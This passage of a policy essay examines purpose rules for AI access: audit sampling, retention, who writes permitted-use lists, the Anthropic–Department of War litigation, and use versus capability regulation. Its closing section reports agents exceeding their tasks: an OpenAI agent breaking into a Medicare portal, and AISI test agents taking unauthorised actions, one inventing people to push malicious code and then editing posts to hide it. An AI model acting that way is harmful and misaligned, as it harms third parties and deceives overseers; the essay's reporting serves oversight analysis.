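Police can also find a car without typing a search, because Flock's cameras compare each plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police want to find. According to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), agencies across the country were using a hotlist that targeted immigrants for ICE. An auditor who read only the reasons for searches would miss these hotlists, just as the Justice Department's auditors missed the FBI's filter.

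Outsiders may find this work harder to repeat. According to Have I Been Flocked, a website that tracks Flock, an executive at the company has told customers that it was removing officers' names, the plates they searched for and their free-text reasons from the audit logs. The site had used the logs to trace searches by a Flock employee, who had looked for vehicles across hundreds of networks and later for a "person on skateboard". The site's *How to Request Audit Logs* says Flock's guidance encourages police agencies to consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers when someone requests the logs.

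An unredacted log can link a driver's plate to "drug trafficking" when the driver has done nothing wrong. That is a good reason to limit who reads the full log, but not to delete the details from every department's copy, since deletion also prevents a city's own auditor from checking them.

### How many records must an auditor read?

An AI company with millions of requests can't investigate each one as the Justice Department does with searches for Americans. It could check a random sample instead. If a share p of all records breaks the rule, each record has a chance of 1 − p of being innocent, and n records have a chance of about (1 − p)ⁿ of all being innocent. The chance of drawing at least one breach is therefore

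1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one use in 1,000 breaks the rule, an auditor needs to sample 2,995 records for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one breach. The auditor also has to recognise it. If auditors recognise only half of the breaches they read, they need 5,990 records for the same chance of recognising one.

| Share of uses that break the rule | Records needed if auditors recognise every breach | Records needed if they recognise half |
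|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 59,914 |

Checking 2,995 records at five minutes each would take about 250 hours, which a large company could easily manage. The bottom row would take at least 2,500 hours, and five minutes is optimistic if the auditor has to find a contract and call a network's owner. If every dishonest user writes "authorised test" and the auditor can't check, the auditor will recognise none of the breaches, however large the sample.

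Small samples can easily miss rare but serious breaches. If the Justice Department's lawyers had read a random 498 of the 9,089 searches for Americans instead of all of them, their sample would have had a little under a two in three chance of including at least one of the 18 searches that lacked enough facts.

A random sample of 498 searches that the FBI had labelled as not being for Americans contained four breaches, or 0.8 per cent. With so few breaches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2 per cent. Two of the four were mislabelled searches for Americans, so an audit limited to searches labelled as being for Americans would have missed them. An AI company should likewise sample its ordinary traffic as well as requests made under a certified purpose.

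Auditors must draw records from all users. In reviews of particular FBI offices, one person was responsible for 43 of the 149 breaches that the lawyers found. Auditors who read everything at only a few offices could easily have missed that person's office. Auditors should also look more closely at accounts with odd patterns, such as that of a landlord who orders far more reports than the number of flats would suggest.

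Finding one breach is also much easier than catching most offenders. If a million requests include 1,000 breaches, a sample of 2,995 will contain about three of them. Someone who breaks the rule once has a 0.3 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the penalty would have to be about 334 times their gain for the breach to lose money on average. For a gain of $100, that is about $33,000. Someone who breaks the rule 100 times has about a one in four chance of being caught in the sample, so random audits work better against habitual misuse than against a single serious attack.

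### Loosening the checks in stages

Checks can start strict and become lighter as the AI's record grows. Suppose a state lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Even if the doctor would recognise every mistake and finds none among the first 100 patients, an error rate of 3 per cent is still plausible, because an AI with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 patients without a mistake. After 500 patients without a mistake, the highest plausible error rate falls to about 0.6 per cent. How long further checking takes depends largely on how many prescriptions the doctor reads each week. At 20 a week, reading 2,995 would take almost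 three years.

These numbers are reasonable for acne creams, because the list excludes the most dangerous drugs and a doctor can judge many mistakes from the patient's record. A patient who falsely claimed to have acne to get a cream for wrinkles would be harder to spot but probably do little harm.

An AI company could use the same stages for a newly approved security team, checking its first 100 requests closely and later ones less closely. This would catch honest misunderstandings early. It would be less effective against a fraudster, who could behave well until the close checks ended, so the company should also resume them occasionally without warning.

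### A minimum design

An audit of purposes needs at least a specific reason, outside evidence for it, a log the user can't alter, independent samplers, and penalties.

The user should give the reason before getting the answer, since the FBI had to close a loophole created by asking for reasons afterwards. One reason can cover many prompts. The hospital's tester could describe the job once, naming the 40 addresses and the dates, and the software could attach that description to each request. Since June 2023, one mid-sized FBI office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners. Staff there told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the work was manageable and that they liked having their reasons on file.

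Outside evidence must come from someone other than the user wherever possible. If an outside firm runs the test, the evidence could be a contract signed by the hospital, along with a person there whom the auditor can call. The auditor should look up that person's number independently, because a fraudster who forges a contract can also supply a friend's phone number. A contract number alone would be no better than the case numbers that police can reuse. If the hospital's own team runs the test, the auditor could check the approval with the manager responsible for the systems and confirm from public registries who controls the addresses.

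The log has to cover every route to the model, including an agent's requests and the commands it sends to other software. Neither the user nor the supplier should be able to remove a field that auditors need. The log should also include refusals, which would show whether a user had tried several reasons until one worked. The FBI kept no record of the requests for searches about politicians and journalists that its deputy director declined to approve. When the inspector general recommended keeping one, the FBI objected that tracking refusals would take resources without giving Americans any more privacy. The inspector general disagreed and said a simple spreadsheet would be enough.

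Independent auditors should choose which records to check and have direct access to the system. The Justice Department's lawyers are independent of the FBI but can't use its main search system on their own. They work from logs that the FBI gives them, and have sometimes discovered a problematic function only by watching FBI staff use it. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and in 2025 its head resigned after the FBI decided to abolish the post and move the office into another division.

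Penalties should depend on what went wrong. Under the FBI's rules, staff who are negligent for the first time lose access until they have retrained. After a second incident within two years, a lawyer must approve all their searches for at least two weeks, and a third leads to a full review of whether they should keep their access. The FBI refers suspected reckless or deliberate misuse for a disciplinary investigation. By November 2024 it had judged more than 800 cases under these rules and found negligence in six. It had referred only one employee for a disciplinary investigation. Nearly all the breaches may have been honest mistakes, but it is also hard to prove that someone lied about their purpose.

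An AI company that finds a mistyped address should have it corrected, but if it finds a forged contract, it should end the customer's access and report the forgery to the police. If both led to the same suspension, honest testers would have good reason to avoid the restricted model or hide their mistakes.

### Who keeps the prompts?

Auditors need records, but many organisations don't want an AI company to keep their prompts. Banks, hospitals and law firms, for example, handle information protected by strict rules. Some have used "zero data retention", which means the AI company analyses prompts and answers and then discards them.

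On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for organisations that had zero retention arrangements. It then deletes the data unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Checking each exchange and discarding it wasn't enough, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, because sophisticated attackers may spread a task over many sessions and accounts, and a thief using a stolen login may be visible only as a change from the customer's normal behaviour.

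Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers that wanted both monitoring and privacy. A customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of this data for stolen logins and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons. They send any warning directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

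This should work well when the customer is honest. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login, and its own staff can judge whether a strange request belonged to a real project. They may also read confidential material that outsiders may not. However, the bank has to pay people to deal with the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

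Sending warnings to the customer works badly when the customer is the problem. If a criminal gang passed the vetting by posing as a security firm, the warning about the gang's attack would go to the gang. A genuine firm might also ignore a warning about its most profitable client. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement what happens when a customer dismisses a warning it should have acted on. The arrangement protects customers from their own staff and from thieves, but a purpose rule also has to protect outsiders, such as the clinic across town, from the customer.

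The 30-day limit also means that an auditor who came every three months would find only the last month's prompts. US law gave the Justice Department up to 180 days to audit an FBI search, and the credit-reporting law lets people ask who obtained their reports over at least the past year. But keeping every prompt for a year would create a huge archive of trade secrets, patients' details and unfixed security flaws, which a thief or a government could try to obtain.

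Keeping different records for different lengths of time would be better. The AI company could keep a short record of each restricted request for a year, showing the user, the time, the stated job and the target. It could delete most prompts after 30 days, once an independent auditor had chosen a random sample to keep. A sample of 5,990, as in the table, would be about 0.6 per cent of a million requests. The automated systems would still need the full 30 days of data to spot a task spread over several accounts.

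The prompts could stay in the customer's storage if the AI company kept a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one letter does. The auditor could read the chosen prompts on the hospital's systems and compare them with the fingerprints, without giving the AI company a list of the hospital's weak points. If a prompt had changed or disappeared, the hospital would have to explain why, and it should lose its access if it had no good explanation.

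## Who should write the list of permitted purposes?

An auditor can check requests against the list of permitted purposes but can't correct a list that leaves out people with good reasons to use the model. Congress wrote the list for credit reports. AI companies write their own lists, though a regulator could write them instead. Who writes the list affects how quickly it can change and where people can complain if it excludes them.

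| Author | How the list changes | Where people can appeal | Who is most likely to be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | It passes an amendment | A court, over what the list means or whether it is constitutional | People the legislators didn't think of |
| Regulator | It proposes a rule, takes comments and publishes a final version | The regulator, then a court | Groups too small to follow the process |
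| Supplier | It edits its terms | The supplier | People who cost more to check than they pay |

### How each author treats outsiders

A legislature's list is hard to change. Congress took 26 years to revise the FCRA thoroughly, and a list for AI could be out of date within months. Courts will interpret a statute but won't add a purpose just because it seems sensible. The FCRA has no entry for journalism or academic research, so a reporter investigating lenders generally needs written consent from each person whose credit report they want to see.

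A regulator can act faster than a legislature and hear individual complaints. In the United States it must usually publish a draft, invite comments and explain its final rule, and a court can strike it down if the explanation is poor. But a regulator can also reverse itself quickly, as the CFPB did when it dropped its proposal on credit headers after five months. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to say plainly that the regulator may write the list.

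The regulator also has to publish its criteria. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts two ways for governments to examine AI models. The EU's AI Office has powers set out in a published law. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may volunteer models for review before release, but a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Both arrangements concern the government's own access to models, but secrecy would cause the same problem for a list of permitted purposes, because nobody can argue that they meet criteria they can't read.

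A supplier can change its list quickly, and it sees the requests, so it may be the first to notice that a legitimate purpose is missing. However, it also reviews its own decisions. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what people who are refused access can do about it. At present, their main recourse is to apply again.

Suppose a student wants to practise attacks on machines built for that purpose. The student has no employer, client or professional certificate, and AI suppliers' most permissive tiers are largely closed to individuals. A supplier has little reason to make an exception. If vetting the student cost $300 and the subscription were $20 a month, the fees would take 15 months to cover the check. A small security firm has a similar problem, though a regulator could help by accepting a single accreditation that covers every supplier.

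A journalist may want to use AI to test whether a baby monitor is as secure as its maker says. An AI supplier could reject the request because the journalist doesn't work mainly in security, and a government that dislikes press investigations might choose to leave journalism off its list.

Foreign users can't vote for the legislators who exclude them, and they may lose access for reasons unrelated to what they use AI for. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that a legal technology company sued the US government after the June 2026 export controls cut off its Canadian staff.

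### The two uses Anthropic refused

A supplier's list of permitted purposes is hardest to defend when the customer is a government. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after they failed to agree on a list.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed some uses that ordinary customers' terms didn't, such as offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban, because it couldn't see the defence department's prompts, or alter or switch off a model the department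 was already running.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

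Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified it, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

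The government also wanted similar terms from other suppliers. HSF Kramer describes contract terms, still only proposed in late June 2026, that would let the government use every AI tool it buys for any lawful purpose. Under these terms, a company could not attach its own list of banned uses to AI it sold the government.

### Should a supplier limit lawful state action?

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, an objection that could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it said AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency that would need a warrant to demand location records from a phone company may be able to buy them from a data broker. A model could then study the movements of millions of people, which the agency's staff couldn't do by hand.

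The government objected to a company having the final say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike Amodei, officials answer to voters and courts for how they use force. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but still wanted the right to decide.

The department also worried that a commander in the middle of an operation couldn't wait to reach a supplier by phone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop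 it.

The government is right that companies are poorly suited to write limits on the state. Another supplier might ban the use of its model to collect taxes or enforce civil rights law, and voters couldn't remove its directors. But a company's refusal to sell does little to constrain the government when it can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The government's argument would be much stronger if only one company had a capable model, or if every supplier imposed the same ban.

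"All lawful purposes" is a very weak purpose rule because it excludes only what is already illegal. A government department that uses AI may even write some of the law that limits its use. For example, the main US policy on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department can amend. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons.

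Congress could set the rules for both uses better than Anthropic or the department could, because its laws can bind the department and voters can replace its members. Until it does, any limit beyond existing law has to come from the department's own restraint or from a contract.

### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two statutes. The first covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance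 to respond beforehand. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

The second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, defines the risk more broadly. Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

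The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic said it had no way to switch off Claude remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

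Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

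The courts disagreed partly because they applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. But they also drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal link.

The majority had a point about new versions, because a department that depends on Claude will eventually need an upgrade, and the upgrade might refuse more requests. But the same is true of every AI supplier, and the department tests each new Claude model before using it. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its limits openly and defended them. If a supplier can be shut out of a customer's entire supply chain for doing that, the next one has a reason to keep quiet about its limits, which is bad for anyone who wants permitted purposes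 written down. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* makes the related point that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not yet decided, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

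### What a contract can enforce

The department could have broken either ban without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic is more likely to notice a breach by an ordinary customer, but a court may not help it much.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that many AI companies' terms are enforceable. A licence to use a book or film depends on the owner's copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't protect a model's weights or output, so an AI company may have nothing to license. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. And a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if the hospital's tester posted an exploit online, a stranger who downloaded it would not be bound by Anthropic's terms.

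Henderson and Lemley found that, as of 2024, no model developer had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. They thought image generators offered perfect test cases, because the licences for these models almost always prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and many users had done so.

This argument applies most strongly to open-weight models, because the user already has the files. A company that runs the model on its own computers can stop answering a user's requests without needing a copyright or a judge.

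Courts have also enforced a purpose limit on information that nobody owned. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc with a licence that banned commercial use, and a buyer put them online for profit. A federal appeals court in Chicago assumed copyright didn't protect the listings but still enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract restricts only the people who agree to it. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York refused to let Genius, a lyrics website, enforce its ban on commercial copying against Google, so the outcome may depend on where the company sues.

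A promise not to attack other people's networks is easier to defend than either of those terms, because it isn't about copying. Henderson and Lemley themselves think that terms against misuse would probably hold up better than terms that stop customers from building competing models.

Even if the promise is enforceable, suing over it might recover little. Contract damages usually compensate the party that received the promise. If the tester attacked the clinic across town, the clinic would suffer most of the harm, but it has no contract with the tester, and Anthropic might struggle to show that it had lost anything. The FCRA avoids this problem by letting the person whose report was misused sue for a fixed sum. Henderson and Lemley conclude that statutes, not companies' terms, should separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

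Contracts are therefore adequate for withdrawing access but weak for punishing misuse or compensating victims. That suggests dividing the work among the legislature, a regulator and the supplier. The legislature could name the broad purposes, set penalties, give victims a right to sue and decide what the state itself may do. A regulator could write the detailed entries and hear appeals. The supplier would still judge each application, but it would have to give written reasons and meet a deadline. The supplier could also allow an unlisted use for, say, 90 days while the regulator considered adding it. The student and the journalist could then take their case to the regulator if the company refused them. A supplier that turned away a government customer could also defend its decision more easily in court, because it would be obeying a law rather than acting on its own preferences.

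### Would a government list restrict free speech?

The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies. Anthropic may decline to answer a question for almost any reason, but if a statute required it to decline, Anthropic or the user could challenge the statute as a limit on speech. Two US cases about purpose rules support different conclusions.

In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit rejected TransUnion's free-speech challenge to the ban on selling its marketing lists. The court accepted that the lists were speech but gave them less protection than a newspaper article, because they concerned private matters and interested only TransUnion and its customers. It considered the privacy of credit information important enough to justify the ban. TransUnion suggested that letting people opt out would restrict less speech, but the court answered that Congress didn't have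 to choose the least restrictive rule.

In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law about pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies bought these records and supplied them to drug makers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. The law banned the sale or use of the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let researchers and others use them. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law singled out marketing messages and drug makers, and that Vermont had not justified treating them worse than other messages and speakers.

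*Sorrell* casts some doubt on the earlier decision in *Trans Union*. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote *Sorrell*, had wanted the Supreme Court to hear TransUnion's appeal in 2002. But the Court did not overrule *Trans Union*, and in 2012 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a challenge based on *Sorrell* to another part of the FCRA, its limit on reporting old arrests.

Vermont allowed many uses of the records and banned one that it disliked. The Court remarked that a law allowing disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances would be "quite a different case". A list of permitted uses may therefore be easier to defend than a list of banned ones, even though it blocks more, because it is less likely to single out a message the government dislikes.

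Neither case fits a licence to query an AI model very well. Both were about records of identifiable people, and the main argument for restricting those records was privacy. A question to a general-purpose model might be about influenza, eviction law or the president's record in office. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a closer comparison for most questions. Congress had told the Post Office to hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people would be afraid to ask. A law that made people certify an approved purpose before a model would answer any question would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

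A law limited to working exploits would have a better chance in court. Courts treat computer code as speech but let the government regulate what the code does. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. That ruling is a sounder basis for the law than the reasoning in *Trans Union*, because a flaw in software that millions of people use is hardly a private matter.

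Vetting might survive as well. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. It reasoned that children have no right to the material and that the checks burden adults only incidentally. A government could argue that criminals have no right to an exploit for breaking into someone else's network, and that checking a tester's credentials is a similarly incidental burden. The comparison is imperfect because proving a purpose can take weeks, rather than the minutes it takes to prove your age.

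Courts also have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts agree, a purpose rule would be easier to defend, although users could still argue that it interferes with their right to receive information.

The strength of a challenge under *Sorrell* would depend largely on how the legislature worded each entry. "Testing a system with its owner's permission" describes conduct and applies equally to a bank, a student and a reporter. An entry that let security companies, but not journalists, examine a device they had bought would favour one speaker over another, as Vermont's law did. The journalist with the baby monitor would then have a strong case.

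## Which dangers does a purpose rule miss, and do capability rules catch them?

A well-written list of permitted purposes would help the student and the journalist, but it restrains only people who have to ask someone for access. A gang that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to ask, and neither does a developer that uses its own model. An agent can also break into a website while doing a job that any list would permit. People who favour capability rules see these cases as reasons to regulate models before anyone uses them. But capability rules have gaps too, and because of one of them, every customer lost access to Anthropic's best models for more than two weeks in June 2026.

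### The case for regulating use

If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, wants governments to treat AI the same way. Perault points out that US law in the 1990s didn't regulate the internet's basic protocols, but anyone who used them to break the law was still liable. Laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices already apply to people who use AI, so Perault thinks prosecutors may need technical training and money more than new statutes.

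Perault wrote the article for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. One of the article's main arguments is that rules on building models would hurt start-ups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance as a large developer can. The firm stands to profit from the policy the article supports, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

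Perault's article argues for punishing harmful uses, most of them already illegal, without making anyone certify a purpose first, so it isn't really a defence of purpose rules. Vetting every customer might cost a start-up as much as complying with a rule on training. Punishment afterwards suits some harms much better than others. A court can order a fraudster to repay a victim, but nobody could repay the cost of an epidemic, and a gang in another country may never face trial.

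An earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), supported the controls on "high-risk applications" that the EU was then considering, because they would make the people most responsible for harm directly liable. It also favoured keeping models open, so that more people could find and counter threats, as they had in computer security. Most legislative activity on AI in US states also does not regulate model-building, according to a survey of bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank.

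Perault treats a model as an ordinary tool. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, think nobody can guarantee that a model will do what people intend, and they still want to regulate its use and consequences. They base this partly on DBOT, a system they built in which several agents share the work of valuing a company. Rules about use suit DBOT because it does one job that its operators chose. But the paper's main example of the problem is Anthropic's October 2026 report that some of its agents had exploited flaws in government websites. A rule about what people may use AI for doesn't obviously cover something an agent did on its own.

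### The case for regulating models

Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known case for rules on models in a 2023 paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that a developer may not discover what a model can do until after release, can't reliably prevent misuse once people have access, and may lose control of who has a copy. A rule about use could therefore come too late. They proposed safety standards, reports to the government and a way to enforce both, possibly including licences for developers.

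California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 1047, in 2024. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment limited it to those whose computing power cost at least $100 million. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

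SB 1047 would have applied before anyone outside the company had a login or a copy of the model. The government wouldn't have needed to know what a particular user wanted, which is the hardest thing to establish under a purpose rule. That makes up for treating a hospital and a gang alike only if enough dangers arise where nobody is checking purposes.

### Open weights and stolen copies

Many developers of open-weight models ban certain uses in the licence, but nobody is there to refuse a request that breaks it. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that hostile states and scammers already operate outside the law and don't care about licence terms. Many people also used the image generators that Henderson and Lemley discuss to make sexual images that the licences prohibited.

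These licences may still influence a hospital or a bank, whose lawyers will read them. Someone can also identify and sue a company that sells a product built on the model. Purpose limits on open-weight models therefore mainly restrain the people least likely to attack anyone.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe openness as a spectrum, because developers can let the public inspect, use or modify an AI system to different degrees. For a purpose rule, the important question is whether people can get a copy of the weights, because a developer that keeps them can publish its code and explain its training methods in detail while still receiving every request. Keeping only the weights private might preserve some of the benefits of openness, though not for a scientist who needs to modify the model.

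A capability rule can help with open weights if it applies before release. Testers would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, as Ansari found they can, and measure what the model does without them. The government could then delay or forbid publication. Once people have downloaded the files, neither kind of rule can get them back. The rule also has to cover the developer, and a California statute would have little power over a Chinese company that published its model in China.

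A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, and the developer may not know about the theft. A capability rule could require developers of dangerous models to protect their weights. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a thief might instead take a secret training method and use it to build new models. A rule aimed at models wouldn't cover the method. Legislators would struggle to define which methods need protection, and a precise definition might reveal something useful to a foreign rival.

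The problem gets worse if dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer if many developers can build models that help people make biological weapons. Strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

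### The developer's own use

A purpose rule relies on the supplier to question the customer. When a developer uses its own model, it is both supplier and customer, so no independent party checks the purpose.

A purpose rule could cover a developer that uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, and it would treat a hedge fund doing the same thing the same way. Most internal work would be harder to restrict, since "AI research" would surely be a permitted purpose for an AI company. That purpose could include training the next model, and an existing model with a dangerous fault might pass the fault on. The same model might also be monitoring the company's computers for intruders or testing other models for faults.

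A developer could require its researchers to certify their purposes to a separate team. That would help against a rogue employee, just as requiring written reasons for searches helped against careless ones at the FBI. It would do little if the company's leaders wanted to use the AI for a prohibited purpose, because they also control the team.

Capability rules often miss internal use too, because many of them apply at release. A company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally doesn't trigger a pre-release review. A rule that applied from the start of training would cover the model earlier, but the dangers may depend on what else the company owns. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one model that can act independently but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Neither model alone might look dangerous enough to regulate, but a company that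 connected them could create a serious risk.

### Agents that do harm nobody asked for

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information.

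The breach happened during what OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls "internal training and evaluation", so no customer was involved. Even if there had been one, checking its purpose wouldn't have helped much. Suppose a university economist had certified that the agent would study medical spending. The certification would have been true, and an auditor who read only the economist's instructions would have found nothing wrong, because the breach would have been visible only in the agent's actions.

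This is also where the hammer comparison is weakest, because an AI system, unlike a hammer, can look for another way in when its first route is blocked. A prosecutor would normally look for whoever intended the break-in, but here it's possible that nobody did.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A record had existed from the beginning, but for almost two months nobody at OpenAI had identified the relevant part. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and staff didn't see the message until the next afternoon.

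A British test in July is even harder for a purpose rule to handle, because the user had a good purpose and the developers' trust. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what AI models can do so that it can warn of risks. It was running seven models on a new simulated hacking challenge and an existing one to compare the two challenges. It had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off.

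In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

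Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

These shares are a poor guide to what either model would do elsewhere. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it couldn't finish without going beyond the task, but agents sometimes did so even with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone. It hadn't specifically forbidden deception either, because nobody had thought that necessary with models trained to behave well.

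Every part of a purpose rule could have worked here and still not prevented the attack. AISI had an acceptable purpose, both developers knew who it was, and the staff running the test were doing their jobs. A restriction on the agents' network access, like the one suggested for the hospital, would have been much more useful. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

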